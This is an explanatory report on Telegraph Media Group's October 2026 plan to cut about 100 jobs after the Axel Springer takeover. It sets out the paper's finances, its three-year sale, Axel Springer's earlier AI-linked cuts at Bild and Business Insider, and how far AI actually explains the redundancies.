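# The Telegraph's plan to cut about 100 jobs under Axel Springer

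## The Telegraph, its three years up for sale and the Axel Springer takeover

On 23 October 2026 Telegraph Media Group (TMG), which publishes The Daily Telegraph, The Sunday Telegraph and their website and apps, told staff it was starting a formal consultation on job cuts. *Axel Springer to Cut 100 Telegraph Jobs in AI Overhaul* (Katz, 2026) put the losses at roughly 100 jobs, which the company has not confirmed. Axel Springer, the Berlin publisher of Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider, had owned TMG for less than four months. According to Press Gazette's *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*, the new chief executive told staff that the aim was a "global, AI-powered premium media and intelligence business".

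The cuts are redundancies, which in UK law are dismissals made because the employer needs fewer people to do a kind of work, rather than because of anything the employees have done. When publishers talk about AI in newsrooms, they usually mean generative AI, which is software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images, audio or video on request.

### The business

The Daily Telegraph is 171 years old and leans conservative. McElroy (2026), in *Daily Telegraph sold to Axel Springer in profitable RedBird IMI deal*, calls it the traditional voice of the Conservative party's grass roots. McElroy writes for The National, whose owner, IMI, was a party to the sale. TMG also owns the Chelsea Magazine Company, a lifestyle publisher it bought for £13 million in March 2023.

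The group earns most of its revenue from people who pay to read it. In 2024 subscriptions and newspaper sales brought in about £206 million of its £279.4 million revenue, and advertising brought in £49 million. The figures below come from two reports on the annual accounts in Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. *Telegraph revenue and profit flat in 2024 amid ongoing ownership limbo* (Tobitt, 2025) covers 2024, and *Axel Springer gave Telegraph £7m loan months before takeover* (Tobitt, 2026) covers 2025.

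| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £279.4m | £273.2m |
| Digital subscription revenue | £81.1m | £87.4m |
| Digital advertising | £20.0m | £21.5m |
| Print advertising | £29.0m | £26.1m |
| Result before tax | £15m profit | £3.9m loss |
| Subscriptions at year end | 1,086,000 | 1,166,000 |
| of which digital | 842,000 | 947,000 |
| Average number of employees | 1,229 | 1,286 |
| of whom editorial and production | 792 | 861 |

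The 2024 column covers Press Acquisitions, then the parent company, and the 2025 column covers its subsidiary Telegraph Media Group Holdings, so the results before tax are only roughly comparable. The company reported 1,086,000 subscriptions for 2024, of which 842,000 were digital, according to InPublishing's *Telegraph Media Group publishes trading statement*. Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises ‘AI-powered transformation’ as it completes Telegraph deal*, gives the total as 1.86 million, which omits the zero in 1.086 million.

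Digital subscriptions are growing, but more slowly than management expected. Anna Jones, the chief executive at the time, forecast in November 2025 that the number of digital subscribers would rise 19% over the year; it rose 12%. The harder problem is that a digital subscription brings in much less revenue than a print one. Dividing each kind of subscription revenue in 2024 by the number of subscriptions at the end of that year gives about £284 for print and £96 for digital. These averages are crude because the counts include magazines and a puzzles app, but the gap would remain even after a large correction.

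Print still made up 53% of revenue in 2025. It shrank by about £9 million that year, but digital subscriptions and digital advertising together grew by just under £8 million, almost making up for it. The group's revenue fell mainly because travel and other lifestyle journalism brought in 20% less. The Telegraph blamed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, which often answer people's questions without a visit to the publisher's site. If this is the business listed as "other revenue" in the 2024 accounts, at £24.1 million, the fall was a little under £5 million. The accounts don't show whether AI Overviews caused it. A year earlier, when the same line fell by 10%, the company mostly blamed changes in the rules on third-party search engine optimisation, which concern how search engines rank pages and need not involve AI.

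The Telegraph's audience was still shrinking after the takeover. In August 2026 its website and apps reached 15.4 million people in the UK, 11% fewer than a year before, and the time they spent there fell by 18%, according to figures from the measurement company Ipsos iris that Press Gazette published. The Telegraph also has 31 newsletters, which reach readers without relying on Google. McElroy reports that the largest, From the Editor, goes to around 850,000 people a day.

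The Telegraph's adjusted operating profit, meaning profit from running the business before interest, tax and items the company treats as exceptional, was £54.6 million in 2024, or 20% of revenue. After exceptional items, interest and tax, £7.6 million remained. The sale process alone cost £12.8 million that year. In 2025 the group lost £3.9 million before tax, which Tobitt attributes to the cost of the sale and a £4.2 million write-down of the Chelsea Magazine Company. Tobitt puts the total cost of the lawyers, bankers, accountants and consultants who worked on the sale at more than £40 million over three years. These costs had reached £31.1 million by the end of 2024, so at least £9 million or so probably fell in 2025. Without the sale costs and the write-down, the group would have made about £9 million before tax that year.

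The 2025 loss is therefore weak evidence that the Telegraph could no longer afford its newsroom. Falling revenue is better evidence, but it points to slow financial pressure rather than an emergency.

TMG also ran seriously short of cash, largely because of the sale. It had a £50 million loan from Lloyds Banking Group, separate from the family debts that led to the sale. When the loan matured in 2025, TMG could not renew it because no lender would commit without knowing who would own the company. It repaid £35 million that year and began 2026 with £20 million in cash and £15 million still to pay in May. The £5 million difference was about one week's revenue. Axel Springer then lent the group £7 million, a small sum compared with the company's price, repayable in December 2026 on normal commercial terms. The exact date of the loan is unclear. Tobitt places it months before Axel Springer agreed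 to buy the paper, while the Telegraph's own account, quoted in the same article, puts it in early 2026 and links it to the period between the takeover agreement and completion.

TMG's average staff numbers rose throughout this period, from 1,197 in 2023 to 1,286 in 2025. The increase of 89 is close to the number of jobs now reported to be at risk. In 2025 all the growth was in editorial and production, where the average rose by 69 while the rest of the company shrank by 12. TMG also made some people redundant that year, at a cost of £1.3 million, so the October 2026 consultation was not the first round of cuts. But Axel Springer took over a newsroom that had just grown by almost a tenth while revenue fell.

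### Three years up for sale

The Barclay family bought the Telegraph in 2004, beating Axel Springer and other bidders. In June 2023 Lloyds took control of the group and put it up for sale to recover more than £1 billion the family owed.

That November the buyer seemed to be RedBird IMI, a consortium of the US investment firm RedBird Capital Partners and the Abu Dhabi-backed investor IMI. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Axel Springer strikes $766 million deal to buy the Telegraph* (2026), names Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the vice president of the United Arab Emirates, as one of the consortium's two backers. RedBird IMI agreed to pay off £1.2 billion of the Barclays' debts. This left it with a call option on the Telegraph, a right to buy the company that it could use or sell, but it never managed to turn the option into ownership. Chris Evans, the Telegraph's editor, led a newsroom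 revolt against the deal. In March 2024 the Conservative government announced a law against foreign state ownership of newspapers, and the resulting rule caps a foreign state's stake at 15%. Most of RedBird IMI's money came from the Emirates, so it had to find another buyer. It sold The Spectator, the weekly magazine that had come with the Telegraph, for £100 million in September 2024.

Meanwhile the government had issued orders restricting changes to the Telegraph's ownership, board, key staff and management responsibilities. These orders are relevant to the later argument about the cuts because the new management said in October 2026 that the sale process had left the paper little room to invest or adapt. Tobitt had similarly written a year earlier that the Telegraph had been unable to invest properly or form a new long-term strategy since June 2023. Still, the accounts for 2024 contain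 a "new five-year plan" with continued investment in journalism and technology. The unresolved sale delayed large decisions about what kind of business the Telegraph should be, but the paper kept running and adding journalists.

In May 2025 RedBird Capital tried again, this time without a majority Emirati stake, and announced an agreement in principle to buy TMG for £500 million (Fortune, 2025). IMI would hold no more than the permitted 15%, and the Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT), owner of the Daily Mail, would also invest. RedBird withdrew six months later. The government had still not approved the deal, and the Telegraph was publishing unfriendly articles about RedBird, including some on possible links to China.

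In November 2025 DMGT made its own offer of £500 million, of which it would pay £400 million at once and the rest within two years. The offer raised competition concerns because the combined company would have held more than half of the UK market for daily newspapers, according to Tobitt's *Axel Springer ousts DMGT with deal to buy Telegraph for £575m* (2026). On 12 February 2026 Lisa Nandy, the Labour culture secretary, issued a public interest intervention notice, the formal step that starts regulators' scrutiny of a media merger (Department for Culture, Media and Sport, *Update on the Telegraph sale*, 2026). The media regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority opened investigations.

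On 6 March Axel Springer agreed to pay RedBird IMI £575 million in cash. It had first helped Dovid Efune, the publisher of the New York Sun, prepare a bid, but then decided to buy alone and paid him a substantial fee for his help, according to Flashes & Flames' *Axel Springer trumps Daily Mail to buy Telegraph Media* (2026). The offer was £75 million higher than DMGT's, with no deferred payment. Axel Springer also had only a small UK business, with about 100 staff each at Politico and Business Insider, so the objection that had stalled DMGT's bid hardly applied.

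The rest of the sale moved more quickly. Nandy told Parliament, in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Sale of the Telegraph update* (2026), that the uncertainty was harming the paper and particularly its staff. On 14 April, in the department's *Proposed sale of the Telegraph to Axel Springer update* (2026), she consented to the transfer of the option and said she was "not minded to intervene" on other grounds. Axel Springer bought the option two days later. Regulators in Austria and Ireland also had to approve the merger, and the company completed the purchase on 30 June 2026. According to Reuters' *Germany's Axel Springer closes acquisition of Telegraph Media Group*, it was the second-largest investment in Axel Springer's history, after Politico, which cost around $1 billion in 2021.

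The law barred RedBird IMI from completing its purchase of the Telegraph and The Spectator, but it still sold them for more than it had paid. McElroy says its interest in the two titles cost £600 million in 2023, and the two sales brought in £675 million. Axel Springer paid about ten and a half times the Telegraph's adjusted operating profit for 2024. At that price, it would take a long time to earn its money back unless the Telegraph became more profitable.

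### The owner and the new managers

Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive since 2002, and Friede Springer, the founder's widow, control the company. Together they own 95% of it, as the Swiss media site persoenlich.com reports in *Mathias Döpfner* (2026). In 2020 Friede Springer gave Döpfner shares worth about €1 billion and the voting rights in her own shares, so in practice Döpfner makes the decisions. The company also has the money to be patient. In September 2024 it agreed to part with its classified advertising business in a deal worth £11.3 billion, which left Döpfner and Springer with the news operation and what Tobitt describes as a huge pile of cash for acquisitions.

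On the day of completion, Axel Springer replaced the Telegraph's top management, but not its editor. Carolin Hulshoff Pol succeeded Jones as chief executive. Hulshoff Pol had run the Welt group and then, from November 2024, Bild, Germany's largest news brand, and has spent more than two decades in media management, much of it on subscriptions and digital growth. Patrick Wehrmann became chief financial officer. Wehrmann has worked for Axel Springer for over 25 years, most recently managing its investment portfolio and financial planning, and spent five years in London at the job-advertising companies Totaljobs and Stepstone. Jones agreed to help with the handover during the summer and then represent Axel Springer on the board of Awin, a marketing network. These details come from InPublishing's *Carolin Hulshoff Pol named as CEO of the Telegraph Media Group*.

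Evans, who had led the newsroom's revolt against RedBird IMI, stayed as editor and welcomed the new owners, speaking of shared values and "stoking up the engines". He and a chief executive from Berlin later announced the job cuts together.

### What Axel Springer promised

In the March announcement, which Flashes & Flames published in part, Axel Springer promised to back an investment programme that would let TMG "grow and expand", with the goal of making it the leading centre-right outlet in the English-speaking world. Döpfner repeated the pledge in April, after Nandy's consent, saying "we will invest significantly in The Telegraph’s editorial excellence and international growth". Neither statement included a sum or a date. The June completion statement, as published in InPublishing's *Axel Springer closing acquisition of Telegraph Media Group*, covers digital transformation, events and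 premium products at length but does not mention an investment programme.

Axel Springer's most specific promise concerned the United States. In March it said it would "turbocharge" the Telegraph's expansion there with the help of Politico and Business Insider, and in June it again listed US expansion among its plans. The Telegraph earned 89% of its revenue in the UK in 2025, so even a fast-growing American business would take years to make up for much of the decline in print.

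Döpfner called editorial independence "sacrosanct", but Axel Springer has a corporate constitution of five principles, which it calls its essentials. They commit the company to freedom and democracy, to Israel's right to exist and opposition to antisemitism, to the alliance between the United States and Europe, to the free market, and to the rejection of extremism and discrimination. Döpfner said in March that the essentials set out the company's values openly and do not limit editorial freedom. In June the company added that the Telegraph would keep its own editorial voice and British identity.

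Axel Springer's plans for the Telegraph included AI from the start. Döpfner said in March that transformation with the best AI tools was "mission critical" for the growth of TMG, and according to the June statement, the Telegraph would use AI "to support innovation and growth". Axel Springer presented AI as a way to grow the business, but did not say which tasks the software would take over or whether the Telegraph would need fewer staff as a result.

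Axel Springer made no definite promise about jobs. In its March announcement it said it was confident that the takeover was "in the best interests of TMG’s employees, audience and customers", citing its investment programme and the American expansion. Döpfner acknowledged the long uncertainty employees had been through and wanted to end it. But the company did not undertake to keep a certain number of staff or to hold off redundancies for a certain time, and its June statement does not mention jobs. Strictly speaking, then, the October cuts break no promise about jobs, and a company can invest in some parts of a newspaper while it dismisses people in others. This is a narrow defence, because staff who had heard for months about investment and growth could reasonably expect more. Press Gazette reports that the scale of the cuts shocked them. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian,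 has since included the contrast between the talk of growth and the cuts in a long critical profile of Döpfner.

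## Axel Springer's earlier job cuts and its instructions to use AI, 2023 to mid-2026

Axel Springer had been linking job cuts to AI for more than three years when it took over the Telegraph. It first did so in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its later cuts at Bild and Business Insider also came with announcements about AI. Such cuts are AI-attributed, meaning that the employer or the press connects them with AI, whether or not AI does the work afterwards. At Bild, the company contradicted itself on whether AI had anything to do with the cuts.

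### Döpfner's letter of February 2023

On 28 February 2023 Döpfner wrote to employees about the future of Bild and Welt, the company's two national titles in Germany. Managers had been reviewing the German business since the previous autumn. Hulshoff Pol, who now runs the Telegraph, then headed the Welt group. She presented the plan to staff with Döpfner and Claudius Senst, the head of the Bild group, according to n4b's *Axel Springer presents future strategy for BILD and WELT* (2023).

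Axel Springer aimed to improve the earnings of its German media business by about €100 million within three years, through both higher revenue and lower costs, according to a passage from Döpfner quoted in W&V's *Axel Springer kuendigt Stellenabbau bei Bild und Welt an*. Some later reports mentioned only one of the two. The Times of Israel's *German tabloid Bild to cut 200 jobs in digital shift* describes a plan to save €100 million, and The Irish Times describes a plan to raise revenue by that amount. Saving €100 million would have meant a very large number of dismissals, whereas higher earnings could come partly from new subscribers.

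In a letter, Döpfner announced "significant" job cuts in production, layout, proofreading and administration, Daniel (2023) reported in *The CEO of one of the world’s biggest media companies just said*. He gave no total. He wrote that AI could make independent journalism "better than it ever was—or simply replace it". He expected software to gather information for breaking news faster than people could, and thought publishers should concentrate on investigations, original commentary and exclusive stories. Reporters, authors and specialist editors were safe in this round, but Döpfner added that this was "not a job guarantee" and that the company would part with editorial staff whose skills no longer fitted, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer CEO Eyes Digital-Only, Warns AI Could Replace Journalism*.

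The plan separated creating journalism, which was to be the core of the business, from producing it, which would become "a by-product, more and more technically supported and automated". The functions that Döpfner named for cuts are all in production or administration. But a newspaper also needs fewer people in several of those functions when it gives up print, and Axel Springer wanted Bild and Welt to become purely digital. Someone who lays out printed pages can therefore lose the job either because AI does the layout or because there are no more printed pages.

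Döpfner's account of how urgent the changes were shifted within months. In February he warned that without radical change the survival of Bild and Welt was in question. In June he told Fortune (2023) that the company was acting "out of positions of strength" and mainly, or even only, because it believed in the new structures. The Irish Times also saw the influence of the US investor KKR, which then held 35.6% of Axel Springer. Döpfner and Friede Springer have since taken almost complete ownership of the news business, so pressure from KKR can't explain the planned cuts at the Telegraph.

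### The cuts at Bild, June 2023

The plan affected Bild first. On 19 June 2023 Axel Springer told staff that the paper would drop six of its 18 regional editions and close two-thirds of its regional offices. Staff in Berlin would produce the remaining editions and manage the regional reporters. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung put the losses at about 200 jobs, and Bild employed about 1,000 people, according to a CNN report republished by Citizen Digital as *Germany’s biggest newspaper is cutting 20% of jobs*. The company confirmed only that the number was in the low three digits. The Irish Times put the cut at "nearly a third of its staff", but 200 out of 1,000 is a fifth. The figure may have been confused with the share of regional editions that closed, which was a third.

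In the same memo, the company said it would part with people who had "tasks that in the digital world are performed by AI and/or automated processes", according to the Guardian translation quoted in NUNS's *Germany*. It would also part with people who could not find a place in the new organisation with their current skills. DW reported that editorial directors, page editors, proofreaders, secretaries and photo editors would no longer have the same functions. Axel Springer also predicted that AI would soon be able to take over the layout of the printed newspaper completely.

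A spokesperson for Bild nevertheless told CNN that the job losses had "nothing to do with the use of AI", and that the technology would support journalists. This is hard to reconcile with the memo in which the company gave AI as one of its reasons for letting staff go. The denial is more plausible for the regional closures, because a publisher that drops six editions and runs the other twelve from one city needs fewer editors and managers whatever software it uses.

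News reports also interpreted the memo differently. Quartz linked the 200 job cuts to the reorganisation and treated the replacement of people by AI as something for later rounds. The Irish Times treated both as part of one set of cuts that would begin in July. None of these reports gives a separate figure for jobs lost to AI. The phrase "and/or automated processes" makes that figure even harder to estimate, because it also covers ordinary publishing software, such as templates that fill pages automatically. The evidence suggests at most that the regional closures account for a substantial part of the 200 jobs, and that AI was a stated reason for an unknown part of the rest.

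Marion Horn, Bild's editor-in-chief, told a staff meeting, "This sounds brutal and it is." The European Federation of Journalists and two German unions, the DJV and dju in ver.di, opposed the plan and called on Axel Springer not to dismiss any journalists.

It is unclear how Bild's staffing changed afterwards. Hulshoff Pol, who took over the Bild group well after these cuts, described its progress at an event in Berlin in April 2026. Lauer (2026), in *"Bild"-Chefin*, reports that Bild had about 814,000 digital subscriptions, compared with more than 600,000 paying app users at the time of the cuts, but had not yet reached its target of a million. Digital revenue grew by 15% in 2025, which more than made up for the decline in print, and the group was profitable. Hulshoff Pol also said that 80% of visitors came to Bild deliberately, and so it did not depend on "borrowed reach" from the big platforms.

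This is a good commercial result, but it doesn't show what happened to the staff. There seems to be no public information on how many of the 200 jobs Bild eventually cut, how many people work there now, or whether software took over the layout. Axel Springer also doesn't seem to have announced whether it achieved the €100 million improvement, although the three years ended in early 2026.

Döpfner may have had a personal reason to keep the group's total payroll from shrinking. Der Spiegel, as summarised in *Mathias Döpfner*, reported that the German state may have waived about €500 million in tax on the shares that Friede Springer gave him in 2020. The waiver would depend on the company's average payroll in Germany and the EU not falling over seven years. Rusbridger thinks the Telegraph's employees may count too, because the gift came before the end of the Brexit transition period. It is not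 known whether Döpfner paid any tax, and Axel Springer says tax considerations have never influenced its strategy. Even if the condition applies, it would not rule out job cuts at Bild, because higher wages or hiring elsewhere in the company could keep the total payroll steady.

### Business Insider loses a fifth of its staff, May 2025

Unlike Bild, the American business news site Business Insider got much of its audience through Google and Facebook. That audience was already shrinking when its chief executive, Barbara Peng, announced on 29 May 2025 that the site would cut about 21% of its staff. The cuts affected every department. Press Gazette estimated that at least 100 people would lose their jobs. *Axel Springer, Internal restructuring in World* (2025), a factsheet from Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, lists about 100 job losses in the United States alone.

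Roush (2025), in *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff*, published Peng's memo in full. Peng's main reason for the cuts was traffic. Peng wrote that 70% of the business was sensitive to traffic to some degree, and that the company had to be small enough to survive "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". Business Insider would therefore leave most of its commerce business, which relied on search, and stop covering subjects that had once done well on other platforms but no longer attracted many readers. It would put some of the savings into a new live events business.

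Press Gazette, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, found that Business Insider had fallen from around 160 million visitors a month in 2020 to around 80 million in the first half of 2025. Simonetti and Blunt reported in the Wall Street Journal that visits to the site from ordinary search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025.

How much of the decline was due to AI is less certain. Simonetti and Blunt connect it with AI answers, meaning both chatbots' replies and search summaries like Google's AI Overviews. Press Gazette blames changes to Google's ranking algorithm and Facebook's retreat from news. Both periods start before ChatGPT existed, so some of the loss may be unrelated to AI answers. Peng wrote of a major shift in how people find information but did not mention AI answers.

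In her memo, Peng described AI mostly as an opportunity. She wrote that the company was going "all-in on AI", that more than 70% of employees regularly used a business version of ChatGPT, and that the goal was 100%. Business Insider had also introduced an AI search function and an AI-powered paywall. Peng did not claim that any of these tools did the work of the people who were leaving. She came closest when she wrote about exploring how AI could make shared services, the departments that support the whole company, more efficient, but she did not specify any tasks or savings.

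Three weeks later, at an event in Cannes, Peng defended the cuts as "very difficult" but necessary, arguing that a company that can't support itself can't do good journalism, according to Axios' *Business Insider CEO details post-layoff strategy* (2025). The Insider Union, which represents staff in the United States, instead blamed strategic failures by Business Insider's leadership and accused Axel Springer of greed in a statement published by the NewsGuild of New York. It also called the passage on AI in the layoff email "tone-deaf". The union objected to celebrating AI alongside the dismissals, but did not claim that AI had taken its members' jobs.

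This was the third round of cuts in three years. Business Insider had cut about 10% of its US staff in 2023 and 8% of its worldwide staff in 2024. Together, the three rounds cut staff by about a third, or somewhat less if the 2023 round spared people outside the United States. Yet a source told Press Gazette that the company would end up no more than half its peak size. If that's right, a good part of the reduction came from a hiring freeze in place since 2023, under which people who left were not replaced. Announced percentages can therefore understate how far a newsroom has shrunk, and they don't count any work that AI takes over when an employer leaves a job unfilled.

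### The instruction of July 2025

Seven weeks after the cuts at Business Insider, Döpfner spoke to all of Axel Springer's employees from a stage in Berlin, mainly about AI. It was the company's first such meeting since it split from its classified advertising business, and he said the smaller, debt-free company was at "a true new beginning". Darcy (2025) reported this in *Axel Springer’s A.I. Edict* from a video of the event on 16 July.

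Döpfner said employees would not have to justify using AI for a presentation or to analyse a document: "You only have to explain if you didn’t use AI." The instruction applied to every department. According to TheWrap's *CEO of Europe’s Largest Publisher Mandates AI Use in Newsrooms*, he set out no detailed policy and did not connect the instruction with job cuts. Employees could use AI as much as they liked, provided they checked the results two or three times and took responsibility for any mistakes. Articles would not need a note saying that AI had helped with them, just as they don't need one when a journalist looks something up on Google.

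Döpfner had used ChatGPT himself to turn a voice memo about a conference into a summary for his executives, and called the result the most perfect document he had ever sent. He has also published a commentary that he says AI wrote entirely, according to taz's *KI im Journalismus*. In it he mocked the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung for deleting a politician's partly AI-generated guest article, and compared media companies that resist AI to a stagecoach lobby trying to ban the car.

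He also told the July meeting that traffic to Axel Springer's sites had dropped significantly after Google began putting its own AI summaries in search results. TheWrap calls this direct traffic, though search traffic makes more sense. So Döpfner wanted everyone to use AI both because he thought it would make employees more productive and because he thought it was already damaging the old way of reaching readers. The instruction alone is poor evidence of a plan to replace people, because a company that requires everyone to use a tool can either produce more with the same staff or produce the same amount with fewer. Döpfner did not say which he had in mind.

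At a strategy meeting with 100 executives in Berlin, Döpfner set the goal of doubling the company's value within five years, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Hopes To Build A New AI-Driven Business*. That requires growth of about 15% a year. He wanted much of it to come from a new "high-margin, hyper-growth business" alongside journalism and marketing media, and said the model of maximising clicks and advertising was over. The goal doesn't require any particular number of job cuts, but it makes it harder for a manager at one of the older titles to defend a newsroom that grows while revenue falls, as the Telegraph's did in 2025.

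### Smaller cuts in spring 2026

Business Insider cut jobs again on 14 May 2026. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, gave no number in the memo to staff, which Roush (2026) published in *Business Insider EIC*. The union counted ten people. TheWrap's *Business Insider Hit With Layoffs for 4th Year in a Row* includes the union's figure and a report that the cuts affected less than 5% of the newsroom, which People Matters' *Business Insider cuts 25% of workforce as online readership falls* rounds to 5%. Ten people would be 4% of a newsroom of around 250, so the reports roughly agree.

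Heller attributed the layoffs to a change in coverage. Business Insider would do less on legal affairs and a few other subjects and more on workplace and markets, where it had loyal readers. The memo does not mention AI. The union disputed Heller's explanation in the NewsGuild of New York's *STATEMENT from Insider Union* (2026), saying the people laid off were enterprising reporters whose work matched the company's declared priorities exactly. The union was negotiating a contract at the time and had asked for a moratorium on layoffs. Peng announced her departure about a week later.

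People Matters also lists a cut of 20 product and technology jobs at Business Insider in September. Press Gazette's *Business Insider cuts one in four staff after 73% traffic plunge* does not count that round when it calls the December 2026 cut the fifth in less than five years.

Axel Springer was also reorganising the Berlin tabloid B.Z. It put its own journalism school in charge and replaced the newsroom structure with a core team of experienced editors and a changing group of trainees. The German news agency dpa learned that job losses would be in the low double digits, with a voluntary scheme and talks with the works council, according to AWP's *Axel Springer Academy übernimmt Leitung der 'B.Z.'*. The publisher cited the difficult Berlin newspaper market, and its plans included AI-supported news for individual neighbourhoods. As far as the announcement shows, trainees would take over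 much of the work of those who left, and AI would be used for new products.

### How the cases compare

| | Jobs cut | Reason the company gave | Tasks AI was to take over | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bild, June 2023 | About 200 of 1,000, in regional offices, editing and print production | Move to digital-only, regional closures, AI "and/or" automation | Layout of the printed paper; others not specified | Profit and subscription growth, but no staff figures |
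| Business Insider, May 2025 | About 21%, in every department | Unreliable traffic, narrower coverage | None named | Two more rounds by September 2026 and a larger one in December |
| Business Insider, May 2026 | 10 in the newsroom | Changed coverage priorities | None named | Same later rounds |
| B.Z., May 2026 | Low double digits planned | Berlin newspaper market | None named; AI planned for new local products | None yet |

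Bild is the only case in which Axel Springer both gave AI as a reason for dismissals and named a task it expected AI to take over. That task was print layout, which the company intended to abolish anyway. The forecast was plausible in 2023 and is more so now, but even if it came true, it would be hard to tell which job cuts were due to AI and which to the shrinking print business.

AI probably hurt Business Insider more by drawing away readers than by replacing staff. If AI answers reduced the site's traffic, and with it advertising revenue, they contributed to the job cuts. Jobs lost this way are those that depend on traffic, not necessarily those that software does well. For example, Business Insider cut back legal affairs reporting in 2026 because management thought other subjects mattered more to loyal readers. Nobody at the company suggested that a chatbot could do that reporting.

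The results at Business Insider also give some reason to doubt the strategy. Peng wanted a company small enough to absorb sharp falls in traffic, but within a year and a half it had to shrink again by a quarter. Bild did better commercially after its cuts, but it had a much more direct relationship with its readers, so its success can't simply be credited to fewer staff or more AI.

A former senior manager told Rusbridger that hardly anyone checks what becomes of Döpfner's announcements. Outsiders would find it difficult to check those about AI and jobs, because Axel Springer does not appear to have published how many people worked in layout, proofreading and the other functions before and after the cuts, or how much of that work software now does.

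## The October 2026 announcement: dates, numbers and desks

The Guardian was the first to report the Telegraph cuts. On Saturday 10 October 2026 it said that Axel Springer was considering cutting between 50 and 100 editorial jobs, according to TheWrap. TMG opened its formal consultation on 23 October. It has confirmed the consultation and explained its aims, but it has not published the number of jobs or a list of the desks affected. Those details come mostly from unnamed insiders, and many of the articles that repeat them rely on the same few reporters.

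### The first reports, 10 to 13 October

The Guardian relied on people familiar with the plans. Two days later, The New World's diary column *Oh, Schnitt* (2026) took up the story, reporting that Axel Springer was preparing to cut a "significant proportion" of the editorial staff, possibly before Christmas. A summary in the Russian trade press, Sostav.ru's *В редакции The Telegraph могут сократить до 100 сотрудников* (2026), is more cautious about the timing. It says that managers might present proposals by the end of the year and that the company had not yet announced anything.

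The plans followed a financial review of the daily and Sunday titles by consultants whom Axel Springer, the Telegraph's new owner, had brought in. The New World understood that the possible cuts had come out of this review. The consultants also apparently recommended sidelines such as price comparison sites and healthcare, which puzzled the journalists. By early October, senior editors had gone to the United States to work on the Telegraph's expansion there, according to Sostav.ru.

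One of the Guardian's sources thought the plans called into question Axel Springer's promise to invest in journalism. Staff also had reason to be confused because Döpfner had reportedly said at a recent leadership meeting in London that the company could not cut its way to growth. The remark is known only from second-hand accounts, and it doesn't strictly rule out job cuts, since a company can believe that cuts alone won't make it grow and still make them to pay for something else. But anyone who heard it would hardly have expected the Telegraph to lose up to 100 journalists.

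### Thursday 22 and Friday 23 October

Some employees learned on Thursday 22 October that their jobs were at risk, a day before the general announcement. TheWrap credits the Guardian with reporting this first. Others heard by phone or email on Friday morning, according to Vesti.bg's *Axel Springer съкращава 100 служители в Telegraph*, a Bulgarian summary of the Guardian's article. An insider compared the mood in the newsroom to a morgue, and senior managers were reportedly in tears as they told colleagues. It is unclear how many people heard on Thursday or why TMG told them early.

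On Friday morning management announced the cuts to all staff at a meeting and by email. Bloomberg saw the email, sent jointly by Evans and Hulshoff Pol, and reported that people at risk would hear individually by midday. The National's version of the Bloomberg story puts this in the past tense, but a Greek version, newmoney's *Axel Springer*, uses the future tense, which makes more sense for an email announcing the cuts. According to The New World's *Brexiteers are leaving the Telegraph* (2026), the individual emails followed an hour and a half after the announcement. If both accounts are right, the announcement came by about half past ten.

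Press Gazette, Bloomberg and TheWrap soon saw the joint email, and AFP obtained a copy, according to To Thema Online's *Ο ιδιοκτήτης της Telegraph προαναγγέλλει «δύσκολες επιλογές», ανακοινώθηκαν δεκάδες απολύσεις*. The email's wording is therefore much better documented than the number of job cuts.

*Nach Übernahme durch Axel Springer* (Lauer and Tabahriti, Reuters) credits Bloomberg with first reporting the restructuring, whereas TheWrap credits the Guardian. They may be referring to different parts of the story. The Guardian reported the plans on 10 October and later described Thursday's notices, while Bloomberg may have reported Friday's announcement sooner.

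A TMG spokesperson told the Guardian that a formal consultation was starting that day and that the company considered these difficult decisions necessary, according to ABC Color's *El Telegraph planea recortar unos 100 empleos* (2026). The Telegraph did not comment when Reuters asked about the size of the cuts, and Axel Springer did not immediately reply to TheWrap.

The redundancies were still proposals on 23 October, so Vesti.bg was premature when it reported that about 100 people had lost their jobs. A UK employer must consult staff before making dismissals on this scale.

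### Hulshoff Pol's memo

The email came from both Evans and Hulshoff Pol, but the press attributed the passages it quoted to Hulshoff Pol alone. In an extract published by Press Gazette, she began her case by saying that the sale had restricted investment and kept the Telegraph from changing as fast as the market required. She added that media and technology had meanwhile changed at extraordinary speed.

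This explains why the Telegraph might need to change, but not why it should employ fewer people, since a company that has been unable to invest for three years would normally need to spend more. TMG also kept hiring during the sale, so the staff numbers in its accounts don't fit The New World's description of the period as "years of austerity".

Hulshoff Pol wanted the Telegraph to change from a mainly British newspaper into a global, "AI-powered" media and intelligence business. Lauer and Tabahriti translate "intelligence" into German as "information", which is probably what she meant. The business would rely on trusted journalism, direct relationships with its audiences and distinctive expertise. Axel Springer had already promised an "AI-powered transformation" when it completed the purchase in June, Tobitt reported.

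Hulshoff Pol wrote that, to achieve its aim, TMG had to change its structure, how it made decisions and where it put its resources, and to "create efficiencies". It needed "clearer accountability, faster decision-making and a simpler, more effective organisation". In the published passages, "efficiencies" is her closest reference to spending less on staff. A simpler organisation could mean fewer layers of management, fewer separate desks or both, but she gave no examples there.

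She also did not cite losses or falling revenue as a reason for the cuts, at least in the parts that have been published. The Telegraph still made an adjusted operating profit of about £48 million in its latest accounts, according to ExtraDienst's *Axel Springer macht den Telegraph zur KI-Zeitung*, an Austrian trade report. That is nearly 18% of revenue, but less than the £54.6 million reported for 2024.

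The published passages mention AI in three places. The first is in the overall aim, and the second is in a plan to use AI, data and technology to "reinvent the reader experience". In the third, which Vesti.bg gives in Bulgarian, Hulshoff Pol wrote that the organisation would use AI confidently while strengthening the judgement, originality, courage and trust that technology cannot replace.

In these passages, Hulshoff Pol did not link AI to a particular job, say that software would do the work of the people leaving, or name a task it would take over. Axel Springer had been much more direct with Bild's staff in 2023, when it gave AI as a reason for dismissals. At the Telegraph, the company announced an AI strategy and job cuts in the same email, and many headlines linked the two. ExtraDienst concludes that it is still an open question how far AI will enter the production of journalism.

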